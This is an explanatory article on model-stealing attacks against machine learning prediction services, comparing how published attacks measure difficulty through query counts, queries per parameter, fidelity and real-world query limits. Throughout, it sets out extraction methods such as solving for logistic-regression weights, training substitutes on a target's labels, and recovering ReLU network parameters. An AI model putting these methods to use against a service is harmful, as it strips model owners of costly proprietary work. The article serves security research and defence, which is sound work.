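# Measuring how hard a machine learning model is to steal: query counts relative to model size and task complexity

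## How a model is stolen by querying it

Model stealing, or model extraction, means copying a machine learning model's behaviour or parameters by querying it. An attacker sends inputs to a model that someone else runs as an online service and uses the answers to build a second model that responds in much the same way. Lowd and Meek described an early attack, against simple linear classifiers, in 2005. Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, copied models they had set up on Amazon's and BigML's commercial services. Most of the literature dates from 2016 or later. Image classifiers are the most common targets. Oliynyk, Mayer and colleagues (2025), in *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good*, found 97 papers on methods for stealing a model's behaviour, 47 of which attack image classifiers.

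### Classifiers and prediction services

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one class from a fixed list, such as marking an email "spam" or "not spam". Its output for a given input depends on its parameters, which are numbers learned during training. Training gradually adjusts the parameters until the classifier's outputs come close to the correct labels on a collection of labeled examples, called the training set. The developer keeps other examples, called the test set, out of training to check how well the finished model handles new inputs.

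CIFAR-10 is a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, with 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images. In *Attackers Can Do Better*, Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber (2025) trained three classifiers on it to serve as targets, the models under attack. One uses a design called SimpleNet and has about 5 million parameters. The other two use a design called ResNet-34 and have about 21 million each.

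Companies that offer such models as a service usually keep the parameters on their own machines and charge by the query, that is, for each input sent and answer returned. In 2016, according to Tramèr and colleagues, Google let model owners charge other users for predictions at a minimum of $0.50 per 1,000 queries. A customer with this kind of access, which researchers call black-box access, sees inputs and outputs and nothing else. The outputs come in three main kinds:

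- a label, the predicted class alone ("cat");
- probabilities, one for each class (cat 0.90, dog 0.08, horse 0.02);
- an explanation, such as a map of the image regions that most influenced the prediction, which accompanies the label or the probabilities.

The kind of output matters a great deal to an attacker. Take logistic regression, one of the simplest classifiers. For an input $x$ made of $d$ numbers it computes the probability

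$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot x+\beta)}},$$

where the $d$ weights in $w$ and the single number $\beta$ are its parameters. Rearranged, this reads $\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = w\cdot x+\beta$, a linear equation in the unknown parameters. Each query that returns $p$ supplies one such equation, so $d+1$ queries with random inputs are almost always enough to solve for everything. Tramèr and colleagues took a logistic regression model off Amazon's service with 650 queries in 70 seconds, and the copy matched the original on every input they tested. A service that returns labels alone gives away only which side of the boundary an input falls on. In that setting, called label-only access, their attacks needed up to 100 times as many queries for some model types.

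Explanations of a model's outputs can leak even more. *SoK* (Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday, 2026), a review of attacks that exploit explanations, reports an experiment by Milli and colleagues on a small network that recognises handwritten digits. The service returned gradients, which measure how the output changes as each pixel changes. The copy reached 95% accuracy after 10 gradient queries, compared with 1,000 label queries.

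### Training a substitute

Solving equations works when the model's formula is simple and the attacker knows it. For larger neural networks, most attackers instead train a substitute model on labels from the target. The procedure has four steps.

1. The attacker gathers inputs of the type that the service accepts. They need no labels.
2. The attacker sends each input $x$ to the target $f$ and stores the answer $f(x)$. Every input costs one query.
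3. The attacker trains a substitute $\hat f$ on the pairs $(x, f(x))$, just as a developer would train on labels from human annotators. This happens on the attacker's own computers and takes no further queries, however long it lasts.
4. The attacker tests the substitute on inputs that played no part in its training. If the test requires the target's answers, those cost queries too, and Oliynyk and colleagues recommend counting them.

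The attacker does not need to know the target's architecture, meaning the arrangement of its layers. In the CIFAR-10 experiments, after 1,000 queries to a ResNet-34 target, a smaller ResNet-18 substitute matched the target more closely (82.50% agreement) than another ResNet-34 did (78.74%).

Many attacks repeat the cycle several times. The four attacks in *Are Spiking Neural Networks Harder to Steal?* (2026) all start with a small set of natural inputs and train a first substitute on the target's labels for them. They then alter the old inputs to make new ones, have the target label those, and retrain the substitute, repeating these steps until they use up the query budget (the most queries an attacker is allowed or can pay for). If each input yields one new input per round, the set doubles each round, so an attack that starts with 100 images will have made 6,400 queries after six rounds.

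Oliynyk and colleagues ran the single-pass version with label-only access, using CIFAR-10 images to query a SimpleNet target. A ResNet-18 substitute matched the target's answer on 81.31% of test images after 1,000 queries, 87.37% after 5,000, 89.95% after 10,000, 91.15% after 20,000 and 91.71% after 45,000. Most of the agreement came from the first 1,000 queries, and the last 25,000 added about half a percentage point.

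### Accuracy and fidelity

Those percentages are fidelity scores. Researchers score a substitute in two main ways, both on a test set of $N$ inputs $x_1,\dots,x_N$ with correct labels $y_1,\dots,y_N$. Accuracy is the share that the substitute classifies correctly:

$$\text{Accuracy} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}\big(\hat f(x_i)=y_i\big)$$

Fidelity is the share on which substitute and target give the same answer, right or wrong:

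$$\text{Fidelity} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}\big(\hat f(x_i)=f(x_i)\big)$$

The symbol $\mathbb{1}(\cdot)$ equals 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 when false. Suppose a test set holds ten pictures, five of cats (C) and five of dogs (D), and two attackers have each trained a copy of the same target.

| Picture | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Accuracy | Fidelity |
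|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct label | C | C | C | C | C | D | D | D | D | D | | |
| Target | C | C | C | C | C | D | D | D | C | C | 80% | |
| Copy A | C | C | C | C | D | D | D | D | D | D | 90% | 70% |
| Copy B | C | C | C | C | C | D | D | D | C | C | 80% | 100% |

Copy A is more accurate than copy B but matches the target less closely. It correctly classifies pictures 9 and 10, which the target gets wrong, and misclassifies picture 5, which the target gets right. Copy B repeats both of the target's errors.

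The two accuracies limit fidelity. The models agree whenever both are right, so fidelity is at least the sum of their accuracies minus 100%. They disagree whenever exactly one is right, so fidelity is at most 100% minus the difference between their accuracies. For copy A, fidelity can be anywhere from 70% to 90%.

Accuracy and agreement with the target also differ in real attacks. After 45,000 queries, the ResNet-18 copy of SimpleNet was 95.28% accurate, while SimpleNet itself was 91.76% accurate, and the two agreed on 91.71% of the test images. The copy was probably more accurate because its training started from parameters pretrained on ImageNet, a much larger image collection.

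Copies of a model reproduce its correct answers more reliably than its mistakes. Oliynyk and colleagues trained substitutes with the target's own architecture, using 45,000 CIFAR-10 queries, and compared their agreement with the target on test images it had classified correctly and on those it had got wrong. The copy of SimpleNet gave the target's answer on 94.83% of the images the target got right and 43.57% of those it got wrong. For the ResNet-34 trained from scratch, the figures were 98.44% and 21.13%. They infer that a target's accuracy limits the fidelity of its copies, so that better models are easier to replicate. Their data fit this as a tendency, but fidelity can exceed the target's accuracy. One of their ResNet-34 substitutes agreed with SimpleNet slightly more often (91.95%) than SimpleNet was right. Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *High Accuracy and High Fidelity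 Extraction of Neural Networks*, measured fidelity above 93% where the test accuracy was about 90%.

### Three goals

Jagielski and colleagues also distinguished between attackers' goals, and most later work follows their distinction. The easiest goal is task accuracy, which means making a copy that does the job at least as well as the target, regardless of which mistakes it makes. This suits a thief who wants to use the model without paying or to sell a rival service. The second goal is fidelity, which means matching the target's outputs on a chosen range of inputs. This suits an attacker doing reconnaissance, who wants to search the copy in private for weaknesses that the original shares, such as misclassifying an input after a slight change.

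The hardest goal is a functionally equivalent copy, for which $\hat f(x)=f(x)$ on every possible input. Recovering the exact parameters would be stricter, but in common types of neural network this is impossible from outputs alone, because doubling the weights entering a unit and halving those leaving it does not change the network's outputs.

No test set can establish functional equivalence, because there are too many possible inputs. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 values with 256 levels each, which makes roughly $10^{7398}$ possible images, nearly all of them noise. Some researchers therefore measure agreement on random inputs as well as natural ones. Jagielski and colleagues trained substitutes for a classifier of clothing images with the target's own starting parameters and the same order of training examples, so the only remaining differences came from tiny irregularities in the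 hardware's arithmetic. The substitutes agreed with the target on 93.7% of the test set but only 65.7% of random inputs. If training cannot reproduce a model even under those conditions, an ordinary attacker is unlikely to get an exact copy by training a substitute. Attacks that aim for functional equivalence work out the parameters directly.

Copies with high fidelity can also give different answers for the same person. In *Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity*, Baltz, Hara and Aïvodji (2026) stole classifiers of US census records and made 5,000 variants of each copy by switching off a small random share of its units. At the mildest settings, where fidelity was very high, the most deviant variant of the income classifier gave a different answer from the copy for 8 to 10% of people. Between 20% and 74% of people got a different answer from at least one variant. The first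 range is the fairer guide to how far two good copies may diverge, because the second can only grow as variants are added.

### The attacker's data

So far we have assumed that the attacker has suitable inputs to send. The survey *I Know What You Trained Last Summer* (Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber, 2023) sorts those inputs into four kinds.

Original data is the data used to train the target. Many researchers also use the term for unused examples from the same collection. Problem-domain data covers the same subject but comes from elsewhere. Papernot and colleagues, for example, attacked a classifier of handwritten digits with digits they had written themselves. Non-problem-domain data has the right format but covers a different subject, such as landscapes sent to a face classifier. Artificial data comes from a program, either as random noise or as the output of an image generator. An attack is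 called data-free if it trains the substitute only on artificial data, even if the image generator was trained on real pictures.

Oliynyk and colleagues compared three of the four under the same conditions, with a ResNet-18 substitute and the SimpleNet target. Their problem-domain images came from the CINIC-10 collection, and their artificial images came from Stable Diffusion, a public image generator. The table gives fidelity on the CIFAR-10 test set.

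| Attacker's data | 1,000 queries | 10,000 queries | 45,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original (CIFAR-10) | 81.31% | 89.95% | 91.71% |
| Problem-domain (CINIC-10) | 68.76% | 83.23% | 87.83% |
| Artificial (Stable Diffusion) | 65.86% | 72.86% | 78.78% |

The attacker gained more from 1,000 original images than from 45,000 artificial ones. Data-free attacks that build their own generator along the way tend to need far more queries. Oksuz and colleagues cite one that took 20 million queries to reach 81.13% accuracy on CIFAR-10, and a version with access to gradients that reached the same accuracy with 2.5 million. The attack with 45,000 artificial images needed fewer partly because it started with Stable Diffusion and ImageNet parameters, which both carry information from real photographs.

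### Why the effort matters, and how researchers count it

Theft can be a serious loss to a model's owner, because collecting and labelling data, finding a good design and running the training are all expensive. Jagielski and colleagues mention a Google model of 340 million parameters that took $61,000 of hardware for each training run. The law may offer little help after a theft because, according to Oliynyk and colleagues, it protects models as trade secrets, and that protection ends once the secret is out. A copy is also outside the service's access controls, so its holder can adapt it for harmful purposes, as *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) points out, or use it to prepare further attacks.

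Stealing a model is worthwhile only if it costs less than training one from scratch or continuing to pay for predictions. An owner who knows how much effort a copy takes can therefore judge whether a price or a daily query cap will deter anyone. Researchers need the same knowledge to tell whether a new attack improves on an old one and whether a defence actually makes theft harder.

The difficulty of stealing a model is usually measured by the number of queries needed. This number is easy to record, converts directly into money, and determines how visible the attack is to an owner who monitors the traffic. At Google's minimum price in 2016, 45,000 queries would have cost $22.50 and 20 million would have cost $10,000. Companies also report suspected thefts by number of queries. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories of training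 their models on answers from its model Claude, collected in over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

Papers often report the query budget instead of the number of queries an attack needs, and the two can differ greatly. The attack on SimpleNet used 45,000 queries, but an attacker who needed only 91% fidelity could have stopped after 20,000. Neither number accounts for the target's size or the difficulty of its task, so some researchers divide the query count by the target's number of parameters and others by its number of training examples.

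## What a raw query count leaves out

In their 2025 review of attacks on image classifiers, Oliynyk and colleagues object that an absolute number of queries doesn't account for how hard the target was to steal. If one attacker copies a handwritten-digit classifier with 10,000 queries and another copies a classifier of 200 bird species with the same number, the second attacker has probably done something harder. According to the review, a more complex model or a more complex classification task can make a target harder to steal.

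Model size and task complexity need not go together, since a developer can train a large network on an easy task or a small one on a hard task. In their 2023 survey, Oliynyk and colleagues mentioned only size, writing that query counts are comparable only between models of the same size because larger models generally take more queries to steal. One of the attacks they list shows that equal size is not enough to make query counts comparable.

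### One count, opposite results

The survey lists a single query count for that attack, 600,000, and copy accuracies ranging from 10.47% to 95.93% across four different targets. In *Model Weight Theft With Just Noise Inputs*, Roberts, Prabhu and McAteer (2019) took a small image classifier from the documentation of Keras, a machine learning library, and trained it separately on four ten-class datasets of 28-by-28-pixel images. Each target has about 1.2 million parameters, calculated from the layer sizes.

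They then sent each target 600,000 images of random noise, in which each pixel was independently black or white. The researchers trained substitutes of almost the same design on the probabilities the targets returned.

| Target's training data | Accuracy of target | Accuracy of copy | Copy ÷ target |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 99.03% | 95.93% | 0.97 |
| KMNIST (handwritten Japanese characters) | 94.79% | 81.18% | 0.86 |
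| Fashion MNIST (clothing) | 92.16% | 75.31% | 0.82 |
| notMNIST (letters A to J in many typefaces) | 88.62% | 10.47% | 0.12 |

Random guessing among ten classes would score about 10%. The same 600,000 queries therefore produced a good copy of the digit classifier but a worthless copy of the letter classifier, even though both targets had the same architecture and number of parameters.

The copy may have failed to learn classes that the noise rarely triggered, which could explain the result on Fashion MNIST but not on notMNIST. The Fashion MNIST target labelled just 12 of the 600,000 images "sneaker", and the copy called most shoes sandals. But notMNIST had the most even spread of the four datasets, with at least 3,950 images in every class, and its copy still gave the same letter for nearly every input.

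Roberts and colleagues propose the ratio in the last column as a measure of how hard it is to steal classifiers trained on a given dataset. It ranks the four datasets in the order most researchers would expect, but it depends heavily on the attack. In a further test on the MNIST target, with 60,000 queries and a shorter training run, they varied the kind of noise. Pixels with random grey values gave a copy with 11.72% accuracy, and pixels that were black or white with equal probability gave 76.58%. Noise from the Ising model, a physics model in which neighbouring pixels are correlated as they are in real pictures, gave 98.02%, a better result than the original attack achieved with 600,000 queries. The best correlation strength was the same for three of the datasets and much higher for notMNIST, so part of that target's apparent difficulty may come from unsuitable noise.

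Real photographs give a similar spread. In *Army of Thieves*, Jindal, Goyal and colleagues (2023) attacked four ResNet-34 classifiers with label-only access, sending each one 30,000 queries drawn from ImageNet. The table shows their results when they chose the photographs at random.

| Target's training data | Classes | Accuracy of target | Fidelity of copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 92.18% | 76.88% |
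| Caltech-256 (objects) | 256 | 78.43% | 61.17% |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 61.38% | 42.78% |
| CUBS-200 (bird species) | 200 | 77.11% | 36.90% |

The object and bird classifiers are about equally accurate, yet their copies differ by 24 percentage points in fidelity. The number of classes does not explain how the copies rank either, since the target with the most classes has the second-best copy. Jindal and colleagues offer the subtle differences between bird species as an explanation. The attacker's photographs probably matter too, because they come from ImageNet, which resembles a general collection of objects more than a collection of birds.

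The same number of queries can also produce very different results against a single target. With 30,000 queries against the CIFAR-100 classifier, the earlier attack Black-Box Dissector reached 15.37% fidelity, while the best version of Jindal and colleagues' attack reached 51.76%. A query count depends on both the target's difficulty and the attacker's method, so the two effects cannot be separated from the count alone.

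### The counts in 47 papers

Most experiments in the 47 papers covered by the 2025 review used fewer than 50,000 queries, many of them between 10,000 and 50,000. Hardly any used between 50,000 and 100,000 or between 500,000 and one million. Another group used more than one million, mainly in attacks on CIFAR-10 and on SVHN, a collection of house numbers photographed from the street. Oliynyk and colleagues attribute this group to data-free attacks, which can generate any number of inputs. Researchers tried fewer than 100 queries only against MNIST and CIFAR-10 classifiers.

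The gap above 50,000 may reflect the supply of images more than the difficulty of theft. The review notes that attackers who use real images can send only as many as they have. An attacker using CIFAR-10's training set runs out at 50,000, even if the copy is still improving. Convention also affects query counts. Jindal and colleagues could choose from 1.2 million ImageNet photographs but stopped at 30,000 to match earlier work.

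The choice of targets is just as concentrated. CIFAR-10 appears in 38 of the 47 papers, MNIST in 21, Fashion MNIST in 18, SVHN in 15, a set of German traffic signs in 13 and CIFAR-100 in 8. All but two papers use at least one of MNIST, Fashion MNIST and CIFAR-10. This makes some comparisons easier, because two attacks on CIFAR-10 classifiers at least face the same task. It also means that most published counts come from easy tasks. The review finds that attacks generally do better against MNIST classifiers than against classifiers of traffic signs, house numbers (SVHN) or CIFAR-10 photographs.

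Attacks on the same dataset can still differ in what the attacker knows. The review sorts attacks by four kinds of attacker data, three kinds of target output, and whether the substitute and target share an architecture, which makes 24 combinations. No combination contains more than 11 papers, and a quarter contain none. The query counts in two papers picked at random will seldom have been obtained under the same conditions.

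### Queries needed and queries allowed

Even under identical conditions, one paper may report the number of queries its attack needs and another its query budget. The number needed depends on the attack itself, while the budget depends on a cap set by the service, the attacker's money, or a monitoring system that blocks suspicious customers. An attack is feasible if the number of queries it needs fits within the budget.

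Papers often treat the two terms as synonyms. The 2025 review criticises this confusion, although the 2023 survey, with the same lead author, had itself defined the query budget as "the number of queries that an attack requires".

A reported query count can be higher than the number of queries the attack needed. Suppose one team allows itself 30,000 queries and reports that number, although its copy stopped improving at 12,000. Another team adds queries until its copy stops improving, and reports 20,000. The second attack needs 8,000 more queries than the first, but its reported count is 10,000 lower. The reviewers could not correct for this mismatch when they classified the 47 papers by attackers' capabilities. They recorded the most queries each paper had used, because the number needed was hard to work out from what the papers reported.

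A copy does not always improve with more queries. Jindal and colleagues trained five substitutes side by side and saw the accuracy of some fall as they added queries. For attacks on language models, *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* (2026) also reports that larger query budgets can make a copy worse. A query count therefore means little without the copy's accuracy or fidelity, which is why Oksuz and colleagues recommend plotting fidelity against queries.

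### What counts as one query

Researchers also differ over which queries to count. An attacker usually holds back some of the target's answers as a validation set to decide when to stop training. Jindal and colleagues set aside 3,000 of their 30,000 queries for this and trained on the other 27,000. Leaving out the validation queries would give a count of 27,000 for this attack, while following the 2025 review would give 30,000.

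Other sources of knowledge require no queries. After using up their query budget, Jindal and colleagues ran their substitutes on the remaining 1.25 million or so photographs and trained further on the images whose labels the substitutes agreed on. With one version of the attack, this raised fidelity on CIFAR-100 from 49.90% to 51.76% but lowered it on Caltech-256 from 64.92% to 63.03%. Pretrained parameters are another such source, but in 29 of the 47 papers the review found no explicit statement of whether the substitute started from them.

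A query count is ambiguous when a model's predictions come with explanations. Methods such as LIME and SHAP explain a prediction by running the model on many altered versions of the input, so one request for an explanation may run the model hundreds of times. Oksuz and colleagues want papers to state whether they count requests or internal runs. Requests are the right unit for estimating what an attacker who pays per request would spend, and internal runs are the right unit for estimating the owner's computing costs.

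Answers also differ in how much information they carry. A label from a list of ten classes carries at most $\log_2 10 \approx 3.3$ bits, and a list of ten probabilities can carry far more. Gradients carry more still. Milli, Schmidt and colleagues (2018), in *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations*, illustrate this with a linear model,

$$f(x) = w\cdot x,$$

where $w$ holds one weight for each of the $d$ numbers in the input. As with logistic regression, an attacker who receives $f(x)$ needs one query for each unknown, here $d$ in all. The gradient of $f$ is $w$ itself, so a query that returns the gradient reveals every weight at once. For a 28-by-28-pixel image, $d$ is 784. One attacker makes 784 queries and the other makes one, yet both have received 784 numbers.

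The advantage of gradient queries extends to neural networks. Milli and colleagues analyze a network with $d$ inputs and one layer of $h$ hidden units, which has $dh+h$ parameters. An attacker who receives one number per query needs on the order of $dh$ queries, while their gradient method needs on the order of $h\log h$, which does not depend on the size of the input. In their experiments with a larger network trained on CIFAR-10, 100 gradient queries were as effective as 10,000 ordinary ones. The target was the same in both cases, so the hundredfold difference comes from the type of answer.

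### How many queries deployed models allow

Whether an attack is practical depends on the query limits that real services impose. In *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2023), Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues asked 271 people who work with AI in industry, among other things, how many queries outsiders could send to their models. The table compares the answers with the number of queries required by 40 published stealing attacks, which the researchers took from the 2023 survey.

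| Queries | Respondents whose model allows this many | Attack papers that need this many |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.5% | – |
| Fewer than 100 | 15.5% | 5 |
| 100 to 1,000 | 4.8% | 9 |
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 7.4% | 16 |
| More than 100,000 | 1.1% | 10 |
| Unlimited | 15.6% | – |
| No answer | 19.1% | – |

Query access tends to be either nearly unlimited or nearly absent. Most of the attacks need between 100 and 100,000 queries, but only about 12% of respondents reported a limit in that range.

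This weakens the link between an attack's query count and the threat it poses. An attack that takes 45,000 queries could run against 17% to 24% of these models, depending on where the limits in the 1,000-to-100,000 group lie. An attack that takes 20 million queries, more than 400 times as many, could run against about 16%, a drop of at most 8 percentage points. Reducing the count below 100 would matter more, since at least 29% of the models would then be within reach.

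These shares are rough because Grosse and colleagues recruited respondents through social media, professional networks and personal contacts, and each respondent described a single project. A model with no formal limit may also have a monitoring system. The 2025 review cites one that can cut off a suspicious customer after as few as 100 queries.

Grosse and colleagues also tested whether the number of queries allowed varies with the complexity of the model. They found no statistically significant correlation and concluded that the relationship needs more study. Their test could easily have missed a correlation because it used input size as a proxy for complexity, and models with the same input size can differ greatly. For example, the SimpleNet and ResNet-34 classifiers of CIFAR-10 take identical images, although one has about four times as many parameters as the other. About a quarter of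 the responses also lacked the necessary data. An owner who wants to base a query cap on a model's complexity has no established practice to follow, and would first need to know how many more queries it takes to steal a more complex model.

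## Queries per parameter

Queries per parameter is the number of queries an attack uses divided by the number of parameters the target learned in training:

$$\text{queries per parameter} = \frac{\text{number of queries}}{\text{number of learned parameters}}$$

To compare targets of different sizes, Oliynyk and colleagues, in their 2023 survey, divided the number of queries an attack used by the number of parameters in the target model. They called this ratio the "efficiency score" and computed it wherever they could find or estimate both numbers. An attack that copies a 500-parameter model with 1,000 queries scores 2, and a lower score means the attack needed fewer queries per parameter.

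The ratio goes back to 2016, when Tramèr and colleagues used it to plan experiments. They didn't know in advance how many queries it would take to extract a neural network, so they set query budgets of $\alpha \cdot k$, where $k$ is the number of unknown parameters and $\alpha$ is a multiplier they raised step by step. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov, 2020) used "queries per parameter" to compare its attack with earlier ones.

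### One equation per answer

Dividing the query count by the number of parameters makes sense when the attacker wants the parameters and the target returns numbers. Each answer then gives the attacker one equation, as in the attack on logistic regression described earlier, and solving a linear system takes as many independent equations as there are unknown parameters.

Take a logistic regression model with two inputs, weights $w_1 = 2$ and $w_2 = -1$, and bias $\beta = 0.5$. The attacker knows the formula but not these three numbers, and sends three queries.

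| Query $(x_1, x_2)$ | Probability returned, $p$ | $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$ | Equation |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.6225 | 0.5 | $\beta = 0.5$ |
| (1, 0) | 0.9241 | 2.5 | $w_1 + \beta = 2.5$ |
| (0, 1) | 0.3775 | −0.5 | $w_2 + \beta = -0.5$ |

Subtracting the first equation from the other two gives $w_1 = 2$ and $w_2 = -1$. Three queries recover three parameters, a ratio of one query per parameter. This works only because the queries are independent. If the attacker had sent (2, 0) instead of (0, 1), the result would have been $2w_1 + \beta = 4.5$, which already follows from the first two equations, and $w_2$ would still be unknown.

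A model with $d$ inputs and a bias needs $d+1$ such queries. On six two-class datasets, Tramèr and colleagues needed 41 queries on average and 113 at most, and the copies' probabilities differed from the originals' by less than one part in a billion. The size of the training set did not affect the number of queries.

One query can yield several equations. Softmax regression, which extends logistic regression to $c$ classes, has separate weights and a separate bias for each class, or $c(d+1)$ parameters in all, and returns $c$ probabilities per query. Tramèr and colleagues used 650 queries to copy a model of this type from Amazon's service. It had 64 inputs and ten classes, hence 650 parameters, so they used exactly 1 query per parameter. They received 6,500 probabilities, far more than the attack needed. Because the logarithm of the ratio between two of the probabilities is linear in the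 parameters, 65 independent queries, or 0.1 per parameter, would in principle have been enough for an equivalent copy.

Another model they copied recognised the faces of 40 people and had 412,160 parameters. They used 41,216 queries, again 0.1 per parameter, and the copy's probabilities were off by around a thousandth. They call the system of equations under-determined, but that is true only if each answer counts as one equation. Each answer contained 40 probabilities, so they had about four numbers for every unknown.

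Neural networks take more queries because their equations aren't linear. The attacker has to solve them by gradual adjustment, which can settle on a wrong solution. The table compares two five-class target models that Tramèr and colleagues trained on the same census records.

| Target | Parameters | Queries | Queries per parameter | Fidelity on test set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax regression | 530 | 265 | 0.5 | 99.96% |
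| Softmax regression | 530 | 530 | 1 | 100% |
| Network with 20 hidden units | 2,225 | 1,112 | 0.5 | 98.17% |
| Network with 20 hidden units | 2,225 | 2,225 | 1 | 98.68% |
| Network with 20 hidden units | 2,225 | 4,450 | 2 | 99.89% |
| Network with 20 hidden units | 2,225 | 11,125 | 5 | 99.96% |

Across all the multiclass datasets tested, five queries per parameter produced copies of the networks with more than 99.9% fidelity. Matching the original on every tested input took 50 queries per parameter. Like a raw query count, this ratio therefore means little unless the copy's fidelity is reported with it.

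### When the target returns only labels

A label from a two-class linear model shows whether $w \cdot x + \beta$ is above or below zero. This inequality narrows the range of possible parameters without determining any of them exactly. Suppose a model has one input between 0 and 1 and switches from "no" to "yes" at some threshold. Each well-chosen query halves the interval in which the threshold can lie, so 20 labels locate it to within a millionth. The number of queries per parameter therefore depends on how much precision the attacker requires.

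An attacker also cannot determine everything about a model from its labels, however many they collect. For example, doubling all the weights and the bias of a linear classifier changes its probabilities but none of its labels.

Tramèr and colleagues measured how many more queries extraction takes when a model returns only class labels. For two-class linear models, Lowd and Meek's 2005 attack took about 50 queries per parameter, while retraining a substitute on inputs near the estimated boundary took about 20 for 99% agreement. At 100 queries per parameter, agreement exceeded 99.9% for softmax regression, and for neural networks it was 99.16% on test data and 98.24% on random inputs. When the networks also returned probabilities, agreement exceeded 99.9% at 5 queries per parameter.

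In their survey, Oliynyk and colleagues list 10 to 100 queries per parameter for these retraining attacks, except those on softmax regression, for which they list 100 queries per parameter multiplied by the number of classes. They apparently used the number of inputs as the number of parameters. The largest of these attacks sent 65,000 queries to a ten-class digit classifier with 650 parameters, which is 100 queries per parameter, but the survey's formula gives 1,000.

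### Recovering ReLU networks

An attacker can also recover the parameters of larger networks if their hidden units use ReLU, which leaves positive values unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Such a network is linear within each region of its input space, and its slope changes wherever a unit switches on or off, by an amount that depends on the unit's weights. The published counts cover the queries used to find these switching points and measure the slopes around them.

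Carlini and colleagues compare their attack with two earlier ones, one by Jagielski and colleagues for networks with a single hidden layer and one by Rolnick and Körding for deeper networks. The first column of the table gives the number of inputs, the size of each hidden layer and the number of outputs. The ratios follow from the published counts, which include weights but not biases.

| Layer sizes | Parameters | Queries, 2020 attack | Per parameter | Queries, earlier attack | Per parameter |
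|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10-10-10-1 | 210 | 65,500 | 312 | 4.2 million | 20,000 |
| 10-20-20-1 | 620 | 140,000 | 227 | failed | – |
| 40-20-10-10-1 | 1,110 | 228,000 | 206 | – | – |
| 80-40-20-1 | 4,020 | 371,000 | 92 | – | – |
| 784-32-1 | 25,120 | 602,000 | 24 | 301,000 | 12 |
| 784-128-1 | 100,480 | 2.97 million | 30 | 1.2 million | 12 |

(Carlini and colleagues print 420 parameters for the second network, but its layer sizes give 200 + 400 + 20 = 620.)

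The ratio works best for the attack by Jagielski and colleagues. The larger network has four times as many parameters as the smaller one and took four times as many queries, so the ratio stays at 12. It is also 12 for a network of about 12,500 parameters that Oliynyk and colleagues list. For one attack on one type of network, the ratio therefore predicts the number of queries across an eightfold range of sizes.

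The ratios for the 2020 attack vary much more, from 312 down to 24. Finding a unit's switching point probably takes about the same number of queries however many inputs feed the unit, so this step takes fewer queries per weight for a unit with 784 incoming weights than for a unit with ten. The small networks in the table are also the deeper ones, and the figures cannot separate the effect of depth from that of the number of inputs per unit.

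An attack with a lower ratio can produce a less accurate copy. A copy of the 25,120-parameter network made with 12 queries per parameter had errors of up to 0.3 in individual weights, while the largest error in a copy made with 24 per parameter was below a billionth. *Beyond Scalar Probes* (2026) states that the 2020 attack needed 100 times fewer queries than the one by Jagielski and colleagues, but on both networks where the two were compared, the 2020 attack needed at least twice as many. The large saving was over Rolnick and Körding's attack.

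All these figures come from conditions that favour the attacker. Carlini and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the architecture, can send any input, and receives full numerical outputs computed with 64-bit precision. *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (2026) rules out such attacks on its own targets, larger convolutional networks running on 16-bit arithmetic, so there is no queries-per-parameter ratio to report for models like these.

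### ReLU networks with labels alone

Recovering a ReLU network from labels takes far more queries. In *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks*, Chen, Tang and colleagues (2026) attacked a handwritten-digit classifier with 64 inputs and four hidden layers of 64 units. Each hidden layer has 4,160 weights and biases. Their attack recovers each unit's parameters up to a common sign, which a further step must determine.

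| Hidden layer | Units recovered | Queries | Queries per recovered parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 64 of 64 | 21 million | 5,000 |
| Second | 64 of 64 | 1.8 billion | 440,000 |
| Third | 26 of 64 | 4.9 billion | 2.9 million |

The first two layers have the same number of parameters, but extracting the second took 88 times as many queries. A parameter's position in the network can therefore affect the query count far more than the number of parameters does.

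One reason query counts can be high is that some units are almost always on. An attacker learns about a unit by seeing it switch, but in *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* (2025), Ito, Miura and Todo found units in trained digit and clothing classifiers that practically never do. Making them switch with random inputs would take a number of queries that grows exponentially with the network's depth. These units break the guarantee of a 2025 attack by Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues, which was supposed to need only polynomially many queries in the number of units.

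How much of a network can be recovered also depends on its activation function. In *Extraction meets Distillation*, Biswas, Ojha and colleagues (2026) compared ReLU with Leaky ReLU, which shrinks negative values instead of setting them to zero. On their largest artificial network, they recovered 51 to 57 units of the deepest hidden layer with Leaky ReLU and none with ReLU. Neither function adds learned weights, so the parameter count cannot explain the difference.

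Biswas and colleagues had access to the target's internals for part of their attack, and they report it separately from the label queries. This distinction matters when interpreting low ratios of queries to parameters, because internal access can replace queries. On a network with 3,072 inputs, Chen and colleagues list 7.2 million queries for a first layer of 787,000 parameters, or about nine per parameter. But they found the switching points using gradients from inside the target, and an outsider would need queries for that step.

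Better methods keep reducing the number of queries needed to copy the same target. Earlier label-only attacks recovered a unit's weights up to sign, then examined 100 to 1,000 further points to determine the sign, each of which took many queries. *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* (Ito, Miura and Todo, 2026) presents a method that determines most signs from about 50 points that the attack has usually collected already, so this step often needs no new queries. The method was used in the first complete label-only recovery of deep ReLU networks trained on real data. The targets were digit and clothing classifiers with four or six hidden layers of 16 units, and the copies gave the same label as the originals on over 98% of 100,000 random inputs.

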